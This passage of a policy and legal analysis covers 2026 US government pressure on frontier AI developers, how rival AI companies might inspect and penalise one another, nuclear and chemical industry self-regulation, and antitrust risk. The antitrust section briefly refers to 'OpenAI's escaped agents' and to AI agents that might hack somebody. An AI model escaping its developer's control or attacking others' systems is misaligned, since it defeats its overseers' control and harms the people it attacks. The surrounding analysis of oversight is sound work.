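On June 12, 2026, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter. It required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to either model anywhere in the world (Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026)). The government did not publish the letter, but Reuters obtained a copy. The stated reason was that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models (Kim's *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (2026)).

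Americans could still legally use both models, but Anthropic switched them off for all customers the same day (Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*), presumably because it could not quickly tell which users were foreign. The company said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" (EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026)).

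About two weeks later, Lutnick let approved organizations and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. He wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place and that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases," but he did not explain the commitment (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). On June 30 he withdrew the license requirement for both models, 18 days after imposing it (Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026)).

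Anthropic fought the Pentagon for months but complied with the Commerce Department within hours. It could afford to lose a customer while it sued. Keeping its newest models off the market during a lawsuit would have been much harder, especially since courts have little power to review export decisions.

### The argument that this is licensing

A licensing authority decides what standards a product must meet, who may have it early and when the public can buy it. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the administration took control of all three decisions for frontier models in the summer of 2026 without a statute. It cites the letter to Anthropic, the limited launch of GPT-5.6 that OpenAI accepted two weeks later, and Axios' July 8 report that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

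The think tank concedes that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It objects mainly to the secrecy. Without public rules, an administration could give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and deny it to the other, or hold back a model that competes with one from a friendly company.

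The administration's answer rests on the legal form of its actions. The June order disclaims licensing, OpenAI consented, and the letters to Anthropic invoked export law to address a stated foreign threat. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee in July that the decision had not gone through interagency review and did not need to (S&P Global (2026)).

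That answer works fairly well for the June 12 letter, because export law exists to control foreign access. It works less well for what followed, because a commitment on "releases" can affect American customers as much as foreign ones, and OpenAI's limited launch kept Americans waiting too. But two companies in one month are weak evidence of a settled system. "Informal veto" may describe the arrangement better than "licensing", since an applicant for a license can usually find out the criteria and appeal a refusal.

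### What officials may not threaten

The First Amendment lets officials try to persuade a private company but forbids them from using threats to suppress speech. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. The commission had no power to ban books, but a distributor stopped selling the listed titles. The Supreme Court held that the commission's conduct was unconstitutional censorship by informal means.

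In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association alleged that New York's financial regulator had pressed insurers to drop it because of its gun advocacy, and had offered one insurer leniency on unrelated violations in return. The Supreme Court unanimously held that this, if true, would violate the First Amendment. Courts ask whether a company could reasonably understand the official to be threatening government action in order to punish or suppress speech. They consider the official's words, the official's power over the company and how the company reacted.

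These cases offer limited help to a company that does not want anyone to test its models, because a demand to test for biological weapons knowledge mainly concerns conduct. They would matter more if the framework dictated what models may say about politics, or if officials pressed cloud providers to drop a developer that had criticized the framework. The latter would be very close to *Vullo*.

Companies have stronger protection against punishment for their own criticism. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California explained that a company must show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can still win by proving that it would have acted the same way without the speech. The department argued that Anthropic's refusal of the contract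 term would have raised the same security concern on its own. Lin was not persuaded, because Anthropic had kept those two restrictions for two years without raising such a concern. Hegseth had also attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael's memo complained about the company's hostility in the press.

Due process usually entitles an American company to notice and a chance to respond before the government labels it a security risk and shuts it out of federal work. An emergency can justify acting first, but Lin found none. A hearing might have changed the outcome, because Michael's memo warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation, while Anthropic had undisputed evidence that it cannot access a model once the department has deployed it.

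An agency also needs a statute that covers its action and a genuine reason supported by evidence. Lin held that the 2010 law targets covert sabotage, which is very different from an open contract dispute. She also found that the department produced its justification after Hegseth announced the result and did not seriously consider milder measures. Government lawyers conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic. They told the court that contractors could still use Claude for work outside the department, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

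These protections are less secure than they appear from Lin's ruling. The majority in Washington found that Hegseth had not violated the 2018 law or the Constitution, so a president with a suitable security statute may be able to do much of what Lin condemned.

### Two ways to threaten a holdout

Suppose one of the six companies in the deadline order has not signed by day 90. The president could have announced either of two consequences in advance.

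| | Probably lawful threat | Doubtful threat |
|---|---|---|
| What the president says | He will ask Congress for mandatory tests, and agencies will buy only models that pass a published test | A company that refuses to sign or attacks the framework will lose all federal work, and its mergers and export licenses will stall |
| Who is affected | Every developer that wants to sell to agencies | The company that refused or complained |
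| Reason for the penalty | The model failed a test relevant to its use | The company withheld a signature or criticized the president |
| Chance to respond | Comments on the test, and an appeal against a failed one | None before the penalty |
| Effect on other businesses | None | Defense contractors must drop the company |

The purchasing standard would still have to comply with procurement law. But Lin accepted that the government can choose its suppliers, and wrote that if the department was worried about control of its operations, it "could just stop using Claude" (Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026)). She also rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers by telling agencies to stop using its technology.

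Thayer (2026), who defends the Pentagon, accepts part of this distinction in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He agrees that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

A president who makes only the lawful threat gives up most of the available pressure. Anthropic's agreement with the department was worth at most $100 million a year on average, while the company estimated that the full set of measures would cost it "multiple billions" in 2026 revenue, at least twenty times as much. The legally doubtful threat also does damage before a court can stop it. Lin's first order came 27 days after the announcements, and by then contractors were reviewing their use of Claude and more than a hundred business customers had contacted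 Anthropic with concerns.

Even that threat did not get Anthropic to agree. Agreeing would have meant abandoning restrictions the company considered essential to its purpose, whereas the deadline order would call for the kinds of tests and inspections it already supports. A threat would probably work better on a company that objected only to the cost.

### When a broken promise becomes a legal claim

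A company might instead sign the White House accord and then ignore it. The accord provides no penalty for this, but the company could be liable under other laws for what it says publicly. For example, it might tell its customers in January 2027 that it has hired an independent auditor, as the accord requires, when it has not.

The Federal Trade Commission could treat a broken public commitment as deception. It would have to show that the company's statement was likely to mislead reasonable customers and was material, meaning likely to affect their choices. It would not have to prove that the company meant to deceive. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine noted in 2023 that the commission had promised to closely watch AI companies' public statements. The commission could more easily check a specific claim, such as having an auditor, than a vague one, such as taking safety seriously.

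Even when the Federal Trade Commission wins a deception case, the result is often an order to stop the deception, and the company is fined only if it violates that order. The commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, so he would be suing a company he was working with.

Securities law could be more expensive for the company. A company that sells shares to the public for the first time must file a registration statement describing its business and risks. If the false claim about the auditor appeared there and was important to investors, people who bought the shares and lost money could sue without proving intent. For statements made elsewhere, investors must generally show that the company made the false statement knowingly or recklessly, that they relied on it and that it caused their loss. Courts often dismiss claims based on vague statements of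 good intentions, so a company's lawyers have a reason to keep its safety promises vague.

A contract requires each side to give something and to intend to be legally bound. The accord probably fails the second requirement, because Trump presented it as "morally binding". Agencies could make the same promises enforceable by writing them into purchase contracts, and a developer that broke them could lose the contract and owe damages. If the developer lied about compliance to get paid, and the lie mattered to the decision to pay, the government could recover triple damages under the False Claims Act. Employees who knew the truth could sue on the government's behalf.

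Contract terms work only on developers that sell to the government, and only while the government wants the promise kept. Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous warfare were also contract terms, and the company had no technical way to enforce them.

Federal agencies have acted against companies for misleading claims about AI, but the best-known cases do not involve a frontier developer's safety pledge. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission acted against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed like a lawyer. The same year, the Securities and Exchange Commission fined two investment advisers for exaggerating their use of AI. The closest parallel to a false claim about safety controls is the Justice Department's use of the False Claims Act against contractors that misreported their cybersecurity.

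All of these cases concerned statements about what a company was already doing. A promise about the future is harder to challenge, because breaking it does not prove that the company was lying when it made the promise. A company is easier to sue if it leaves the promise on its website after abandoning the practice, because customers are still reading a claim that is no longer true.

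## How could AI companies enforce rules on one another?

Courts and agencies can punish only some broken safety promises, and usually long afterward. Under the deadline order, the other five companies would respond first. They would have to find out what a rival was doing, decide whether it had broken a rule, penalize it if it had, and determine when it could return to good standing.

### From inspection to readmission

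Most of the evidence of a breach would be on the offender's computers. Under mutual inspection, engineers from one company would visit another, read its test records and rerun some of the tests. They would know where to look because they build similar models, but they would return to their jobs knowing how a competitor trains its models. A shared auditor, paid by all six companies but controlled by none, would avoid much of this problem because it would tell the others only whether a company had passed. Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* includes a version of their scheme in which a single auditor tests several developers' models.

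Cloud companies could help check what AI developers declare, because they know how much computing capacity each customer uses. They might notice a large undeclared training run, though they could not easily tell whether anyone had tested the resulting model. Some suppliers also compete with their customers, such as Google, which rents computing capacity to Anthropic.

Somebody then has to judge the evidence. If the other five companies vote, each may gain from a guilty verdict that delays a competitor's next model, or may excuse the conduct because it is doing the same thing itself. The voting rule also matters, as it did for expulsions from the Fair Labor Association. If a penalty under the deadline order required all five votes, an offender would need only one ally to block it. An arbitration panel would be more credible. The accused company would choose one arbitrator, the other companies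 a second, and those two arbitrators a third. Any panel could more easily apply a rule against releasing a model before the auditor reports than a rule requiring "adequate" testing.

The most obvious penalty is a payment, which the companies could write into a contract. But American courts generally enforce a sum fixed in advance only if it is a reasonable estimate of the harm from a breach, and they reject one meant to frighten the parties into compliance. The harm to Meta when xAI skips a safety test is hard to estimate, so a court might not enforce a payment large enough to deter xAI. Each company could leave a deposit with a trustee, which would make the money easier to collect, but the penalty would be just as open to challenge in court.

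They could instead suspend an offender from sharing in information about threats, such as new ways of getting past a model's safeguards. They would lose little by this, but it might hurt the public, because a developer that misses a warning keeps running a vulnerable model. They could keep passing on urgent warnings and withhold only research and test data, but the penalty would be milder.

Insurers could also respond to a finding by raising the offender's premium or refusing to cover it, and a cloud company could refuse capacity for new training until the offender fixed the fault. Nvidia could stop selling chips to the offender, but it would lose the sales, and the chips it had already delivered would keep working. A joint refusal to deal with a competitor may also be an unlawful boycott.

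Shareholders might also put pressure on AI companies, whether or not rivals do. In January, Fortune (2026) pointed out that shareholders could sue a publicly traded developer if it had hired no auditor and its share price fell after something went wrong.

Finally, the framework needs a way for offenders to rejoin. A company that has been permanently expelled has no reason to follow any of the rules, and nobody inspects it. But if it can return after a month, it could accept the penalty in exchange for a head start. The framework could keep the untested model off the market until it passes the required tests, which would remove the head start, and then require more frequent inspections for a year, which would raise the chance of catching another violation.

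Most of these designs leak something to competitors, and some leak far more than others.

| Design | What rivals learn |
|---|---|
| Mutual inspection | Training methods, test results and unreleased products |
| Shared auditor | A pass or a fail, and a hint that a new model is nearly ready |
| Computing supplier's records | The size and timing of training runs, if the supplier is itself a rival |
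| Arbitration panel | The decision, without the technical evidence |
| Contractual damages | The size of the payment, and much more if the dispute reaches open court |
| Suspension from shared threat information | Nothing new, and they stop receiving the offender's own warnings |
| Higher insurance premium | Little, because only the insurer needs the audit |
| Loss of computing capacity | That the offender's next model will probably be late |
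| Inspection before readmission | How the company repaired the fault, or only the result if an auditor does the work |

### How large a penalty must be

A company that thinks only about money will follow a rule when breaking it does not pay. Let *G* be its gain from cheating, *p* the chance that the others catch it, and *F* the penalty if they do. It complies when

*p* × *F* ≥ *G*

Suppose, with invented figures, that a company would gain $2 billion by releasing a model without the agreed tests, and that the others have a 25 percent chance of finding out. To deter it, the penalty must be at least $8 billion, since a quarter of that is $2 billion. With a penalty of $7 billion, the company would expect to lose $1.75 billion, less than its gain, and would cheat.

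Better inspection allows smaller penalties. If the chance of detection rises to 80 percent, a penalty of $2.5 billion is enough. Four independent inspections in a year, each with a 25 percent chance of finding the breach, have a combined chance of about 68 percent, which lowers the necessary penalty to about $2.9 billion. This assumes that the company still pays the whole penalty, and gains no more than $2 billion, if inspectors find the breach late in the year.

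The same reasoning applies to the prisoner's dilemma described at the start. In that table, racing earned a company one point more than slowing down, whatever its rival did, so an expected penalty of more than one point for racing would make slowing down the better choice.

Inspectors can make mistakes. If they wrongly accuse an honest company 5 percent of the time, cheating raises the chance of a penalty by only 20 percentage points, from 5 percent to 25, so the penalty must rise to $10 billion. An honest company would also expect to lose $500 million to false accusations, which is a good reason not to join. Allowing appeals to an arbitration panel is therefore worthwhile even if it slows enforcement.

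The other companies also have to be willing to punish an offender. Suppose that doing so would cost $300 million in legal fees and lost business, and that each of the five other companies would gain $100 million from keeping the agreement credible. Punishment would be worthwhile for the group, which would gain $500 million in total. But a company that acted alone would bear the full $300 million cost to gain $100 million, so each would wait for another to act. If they had agreed beforehand to split the cost equally, each would pay $60 million to gain $100 million.

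Without such an arrangement, a company tempted to cheat can reasonably doubt that the others would penalize it if they caught it. If it thinks the chance is only 50 percent, the penalty needed to deter it doubles from $8 billion to $16 billion.

Companies that can leave an agreement at any time are unlikely to pay sums like these, since an offender would leave rather than pay more than it would lose by leaving. Suspending its access to shared information would be an even weaker penalty. If access were worth $500 million a year to a developer, the others would have to exclude it for 16 years to impose an $8 billion loss. For a rule that is very profitable to break, the companies would need either to get much better at detecting violations or to have someone outside the agreement impose a penalty.

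### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and that year American electric utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants. Claims Journal (2010) credits the recommendation of a panel that President Jimmy Carter had set up, but Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* says that utility chief executives incorporated INPO before the panel released its final report. Neither account says that a president ordered the utilities to found INPO.

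The utilities had a financial reason to watch one another. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, all reactor operators help pay if the damages from an accident at one plant exceed that plant's insurance. Devanney, who blogs about nuclear power, argues that the Three Mile Island accident made the utilities realize they were in effect each other's insurers.

INPO inspects plants with its own inspectors and experienced staff lent by other utilities. It gives plants numerical grades and presents the results to chief executives, who attend the inspectors' debriefings and a conference with the heads of other utilities. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, lists their involvement among the reasons INPO works. The inspection reports are otherwise confidential. If a plant does not improve, INPO takes the matter to the company's board. Slides published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, list executive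 changes and even a plant shutdown among the possible results. The grades also affect insurance premiums, and Devanney thinks a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

INPO took time to establish these powers. According to the CSIS slides, some members challenged it during its first five years, and it gained authority only after senior executives reviewed the dispute. AI companies that signed an enforcement scheme on day 90 might have the same dispute the first time an inspector criticized one of them.

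INPO also has the backing of a government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors and can close them. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox's 2000 study of the chemical industry, reports that INPO had twice shown the NRC its own assessment of a member, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one of those cases. INPO seldom needs this threat, but every member knows that INPO can go to the NRC.

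By 2026 every American utility with a nuclear plant belonged to INPO. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, called INPO's inspections "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" (Camacho, 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*). The NRC trusts INPO enough to leave oversight of some training programs to it.

All three quantities in the formula favor compliance here. Site visits and continuous monitoring make detection likely, and losing a plant is an enormous penalty. The gain from cheating is small, partly because regulation limited competition among utilities, as King and Lenox note. Safety can even save a utility money, since an INPO executive told Camacho that restarting a plant after a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. By contrast, an AI developer that skips a month of tests may take customers from the rivals that ran them.

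It is hard to say how much INPO itself has achieved. The United States has had no reactor accident comparable to Three Mile Island since 1979, but the government also tightened its own rules after that accident. Researchers can't compare members with non-members because every utility that runs reactors is a member. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger observe in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* that this difficulty is typical of concentrated industries, where almost every company joins at about the same time.

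### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

Many chemical companies stayed out of their industry's program, so researchers could compare participants with nonparticipants. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, an American trade group with about 180 members, started the program, Responsible Care, in October 1989. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and in polls, the share of the public with a favorable view of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. Most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so accidents at careless companies also hurt careful ones.

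All members of the association had to adopt ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. The codes told companies to keep reducing their waste but not by how much, and according to King and Lenox, a program to use less office paper could have qualified. Each company assessed its own progress every year and its chief executive signed the result, but no outsider had to check it. A member of the association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so when King and Lenox wrote.

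King and Lenox measured the program's effect with the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database to which factories must report their emissions. They followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. The program included 130 of those companies in 1990 and 160 by 1996. The researchers weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, estimated how much a facility of a given size and type would normally emit, and recorded how far each facility's emissions were above or below that estimate. Then they compared how quickly members and non-members improved.

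In one statistical model, members improved more slowly than non-members. In another, which compares each company before and after it joined or left, membership made no significant difference. Few companies switched during those years, so the second result is weak evidence either way. Total toxic emissions in the industry fell by nearly half over the period, but the improvement sped up after 1990 only among companies outside the program. King and Lenox also found that companies that polluted the most for their size and type were more likely to join, perhaps because they had the most to gain from a respectable label.

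That last finding complicates the comparison. If companies joined because they were struggling to reduce pollution, the program would look worse than it was. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger addressed this by using the fact that a company joins on behalf of all its plants. Suppose political pressure over a plant in New Jersey persuades its owner to join. The owner's plant in Louisiana also enters the program, although the pressure in New Jersey does nothing to reduce the Louisiana plant's pollution. By using conditions at a company's other plants to predict membership, the researchers could separate the program's effect from the reasons for joining.

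The data covered 2,735 plants and 1,523 companies from 1988 to 2001. Members' plants did not reduce their pollution, relative to their size, any more than comparable plants outside the program. In several versions of the analysis, toxic air pollution relative to size was 7 to 9 percent higher at members' plants. The average plant reduced this ratio by about 6 percent a year, so joining offset more than a year of typical reductions.

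Both studies measured emissions, so they don't show whether Responsible Care prevented accidents or improved transport safety. According to one campaign group, the program also did poorly on openness to the public. The association had invited people to "track us", so PIRG (1998) telephoned 187 member facilities with seven basic questions. At 72 of them, callers could not reach anyone to answer the questions.

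By 2002 the industry had replaced the original codes and added a mandatory security program with outside verification, an industry representative told The Duke Chronicle (2002). The two studies are therefore evidence about self-assessment without penalties, which is how the industry regulated itself for the first 12 years. King and Lenox suspected that effective self-regulation needs penalties from "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a company and gain nothing from punishing it.

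The White House accord has the same weakness as the early Responsible Care program, since each company sets its own targets, but the accord does require an external auditor. At INPO, inspectors decide what good performance is instead of leaving that to the companies, and they can report a bad result to a regulator.

### What AI companies had built by late 2026

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry association, already runs an exchange of safety information. The forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* (2025) introduced it in March 2025. Members may share information about flaws in their models, such as ways around safeguards, and about attempts by outsiders to break into or manipulate a model. They may also share information about capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone build a biological weapon.

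The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* (2026) reports that members exchanged all three kinds of information under procedures designed to protect trade secrets and comply with antitrust law. It says the Forum used the material to develop test data and guidance. The update mentions no penalty for a member that withholds information.

A company that reports a new attack on its model can expect useful warnings in return, while one that reports its own breach of a rule can expect only trouble. The exchange therefore shows that rivals can handle each other's secrets, but it is poor evidence that they would report their own breaches. The Frontier Model Forum's own *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) warns against confusing information sharing with incident reporting, because a mechanism built for one may serve the other badly.

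On June 17, at the G7 summit of large democracies in Evian, France, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind told heads of government that the world needed "a U.S.-led standards body" working closely with other democracies. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked them not to "cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine". Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) advised governments to accept the company leaders' proposal, provided that governments and civil society also help write the standards and that compliance is compulsory.

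Brookings cites two international precedents. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, can blacklist a country that ignores them, and banks then treat that country with suspicion. The Basel Committee sets capital rules for banks, and national regulators enforce them. Governments supply the penalty in both cases, so neither precedent helps companies that must enforce rules without government backing.

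Google, OpenAI and Anthropic began work on a standards body without a government. OpenAI confirmed the work on September 15. The body is based on Hassabis's idea and modeled on FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers (Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026)). The companies tentatively called it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. Those standards would cover observation well, but Stan also notes that the companies had not said what enforcement powers the body would have.

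The companies had wanted federal oversight. The White House drafted an order for a public-private regulator, but the effort stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it, according to a Chinese-language account by 李, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved. The deadline order makes the same demand, but of six companies rather than three, and with a date attached. The other three include Meta and Nvidia, so a president who wanted all six to police one another would start with a divided group.

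The planners also disagreed about whether the new body should test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some testing, but some planners doubted that it had the resources to keep up.

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, prefers to separate the people who write the standards from the companies that must follow them. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) argues that AI developers already have safety frameworks, review committees and published test results, but no independent person checks that they followed their own procedures. He wants a written standard and a corps of auditors to verify compliance with it. He does not want a new federal agency, because the Supreme Court's June 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* lets the president fire the heads of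 nearly all federal agencies.

His model is accounting. In 1973 professional bodies of accountants set up an international committee to write standards, and for 25 years it operated as a club. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, refused to recognize the committee's rules unless the committee changed. In 2001 the committee became an independent board whose full-time members gave up their ties to accounting firms. Since 2009 a group of securities regulators has been able to veto appointments to the board but not its standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use the standards.

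This history supports Gadinis's point about independence better than his doubts about government. The club reformed because a regulator had something it wanted, and companies follow the standards because the law in those jurisdictions requires it. Auditing has also failed badly, as when Arthur Andersen earned large fees from the energy company Enron while approving its accounts for years before it collapsed in 2001. Shared auditors for AI would need protection from the same temptation. For example, a common fund could pay their fees and assign them to companies.

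Others doubt that such a small industry needs private auditors. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) suggested that with only about five frontier developers, government assessors could be faster and more independent. An August commentary in Fortune (2026) instead expressed hope that a legal requirement for independent checks would create a market for verifiers and eventually bring in insurers. Insurers would be especially useful enforcers because they lose money when a careless customer causes harm, which gives them a reason to act on a bad audit.

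### Developers outside the agreement

Peer enforcement applies only to companies that have agreed to it. For a developer outside the agreement, the penalty in the formula is zero, so any gain from skipping the tests makes skipping them worthwhile. That developer may also gain more than usual because its rivals have accepted delays.

INPO was facing this problem in 2026. Camacho found that only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot program for new kinds of reactor belonged to INPO's program for reactor suppliers. Oklo hoped to join that year, while an adviser to Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, said that newcomers question any expense that doesn't directly earn money and have not yet seen how INPO's methods improve reliability. These startups still have to satisfy the government, whereas an AI startup that declined to join a private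 framework would have no federal licensing agency to satisfy.

Some developers may be outside because the founders did not include them. 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open-source models were not expected to be in the new standards authority's first round of assessments, though its standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Critics within the industry feared that the authority would become a barrier to entry. If the leading companies write tests that only a large company can afford, a small developer may stay out even if its models are safe. Free test software and fees that rise with a company's revenue would make joining easier.

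How much outsiders matter depends on what the members have agreed to do. Suppose the members are six months ahead of the best outsider. If testing delays each release by a month while research continues, the lead that customers see will shrink to five months and stay there. If the members stop training for a month with every new model and the outsider never stops, the lead will be gone after six models. An agreement on tests can therefore survive for years despite outsiders, while a coordinated slowdown may not.

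Members have some influence over American companies that have not joined. A cloud company could require its customers to pass the common tests, large buyers could ask for the auditor's certificate, and an insurer could charge more to companies without one. These measures would mostly not affect Chinese developers, because they can use Chinese cloud companies and serve Chinese customers. Cutting off their supply of American chips is a matter for governments, and American companies could hardly inspect a laboratory in Beijing without permission from both the American and Chinese governments.

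Other companies can test an open-weight model without its developer's cooperation, so they could find a dangerous capability more easily than in a rival's private model. But by then many people will have copies, some will have trained the safeguards out of them, and no penalty on the developer can bring the copies back. A framework would therefore have to require a member's model to pass its tests before the member published the weights. If a developer was outside the agreement, members could at most test each of its new models as soon as it appeared, warn the public and strengthen their own defenses against it.

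## Would such an agreement break antitrust law?

The six companies would expose themselves to antitrust suits if they inspected and punished one another, because they are competitors and the framework would limit what each may sell. Warning each other about hackers would carry little risk, but if they agreed to release models more slowly, a court could rule against them without considering their reasons.

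The main law is section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits every "contract, combination … or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Read literally, it would ban most business contracts, because they limit what the parties can do. The Supreme Court has therefore held since 1911 that it bans only unreasonable restraints. A plaintiff has to prove that separate companies made an agreement and that it restrains trade unreasonably.

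### What counts as an agreement

Companies can make an agreement without signing anything or speaking to each other. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of a Texas cinema chain wrote to eight film distributors, asking them to impose minimum ticket prices on cheaper cinemas. Each copy of the letter named all eight. Nobody proved that the distributors had discussed it, but they largely did what it asked, and the Supreme Court upheld a finding that they had conspired. Each had known that the plan depended on the others and had gone along with it. A presidential summons would also name every recipient, so section 1 might still apply if six companies adopted identical rules one at a time, without a joint document.

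Companies do not break antitrust law merely by acting alike. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers accused regional telephone companies of agreeing to stay out of each other's territories. The Supreme Court threw out the case because each company had good reasons of its own not to expand. If Google delayed a model after reading about OpenAI's escaped agents, and Meta then did the same, they would not have made an agreement.

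Four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini tested this distinction on September 18, 2026, when they sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI (named as SpaceXAI). They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, mostly through the public replies to Dario Amodei's essay six days earlier, and that slower progress makes their subscriptions worth less (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own or to the industry asking the government for regulation.

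The executives' public statements are weak evidence of an agreement. Sam Altman said publicly that he agreed with Amodei, but that is an opinion, and the replies did not commit anyone to a particular delay. The complaint also cites the July statement by AI company employees, but that was a request to the government, and the Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying from antitrust claims since 1961.

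The case would be stronger if the companies actually slowed down. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company that slowed down would be acting against its own interest unless it had some understanding with the others. Courts accept such behavior as circumstantial evidence of an agreement. The companies could answer that each had its own reason for caution, such as fear of being sued if its AI agents hacked somebody.

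The Federal Trade Commission can act against an offer to cooperate even if nobody accepts it. In 2006 it charged Valassis, a publisher of newspaper advertising inserts, because its chief executive had described on an investor call the terms on which the company would end a price war with its only rival. Valassis settled. Anthropic's June statement that it would expect to slow down if others verifiably did so is also a conditional offer, though it concerned public safety and a verification system that did not exist. Only the commission can bring this kind of claim, so subscribers could not sue on this basis.

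OpenAI's charter shows how a promise by one company can turn into an agreement. It commits OpenAI to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. Felstead (2026) argues in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that OpenAI may be able to promise on its own to stop competing, but that it can hardly assist a rival without the rival's consent. Felstead also notes that the charter doesn't define such a project or how close it must come, so the clause may never take effect.

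### Per se illegality and the rule of reason

Once a plaintiff has proved an agreement, the court decides how closely to examine it. Some agreements are per se illegal, which means the court condemns them without asking about their purpose or effect, so even a good purpose is no defense. They include agreements among competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output.

Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs harm to competition against benefits to competition. Suppose the six companies agree that every new model must pass a test for biological weapons knowledge before release, and that the test takes two weeks. The case would proceed in three steps:

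1. The plaintiff must show substantial harm to competition. It might show that the six companies make nearly all frontier models and that customers now wait longer for better ones.
2. The companies must show a benefit to competition. They might argue that a common test lets customers compare models, and that more businesses buy AI when they trust it.
3. The plaintiff can respond that a less restrictive rule would bring the same benefit. Publishing each model's score, for example, would let customers compare without blocking anybody's release.

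If the companies get past the third step, the court weighs the remaining harm against the benefit. Plaintiffs usually lose rule of reason cases, often at the first step, so the choice of test can decide the outcome.

Courts sometimes take a middle course, called a "quick look", when someone with "even a rudimentary understanding of economics" could see that an arrangement harms customers (Felstead, 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*). The companies then have to justify the arrangement before the plaintiff has proved much.

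The companies have some room to argue that the rule of reason should apply instead of the per se rule. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), about limits on televised college football, the Supreme Court treated output limits as normally per se illegal but applied the rule of reason because sports teams cannot offer games unless they agree on rules. The NCAA still lost. Felstead notes that courts may also decline to apply the per se rule when they have little experience with a type of arrangement. No court has ruled on a safety agreement among AI developers, so the companies have a good argument on this point. Their argument that the product requires cooperation is weaker, because they were already selling frontier models without it.

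### Who can sue, and for how much

| Plaintiff | What it can seek |
|---|---|
| Justice Department | Criminal fines, prison sentences, orders to stop, and triple damages for harm to the government as a customer |
| Federal Trade Commission | Orders to stop |
| State attorneys general | Orders to stop, triple damages for their residents, and claims under state antitrust law |
| Customers and excluded rivals | Triple damages, legal fees and orders to stop |

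The Justice Department normally saves criminal charges for per se offenses, and usually for secret ones, so it would be unlikely to prosecute executives for a public agreement that a president had requested. Private suits are the greater danger. Felstead's paper cites the Federal Trade Commission's statement that businesses and individuals bring most antitrust cases.

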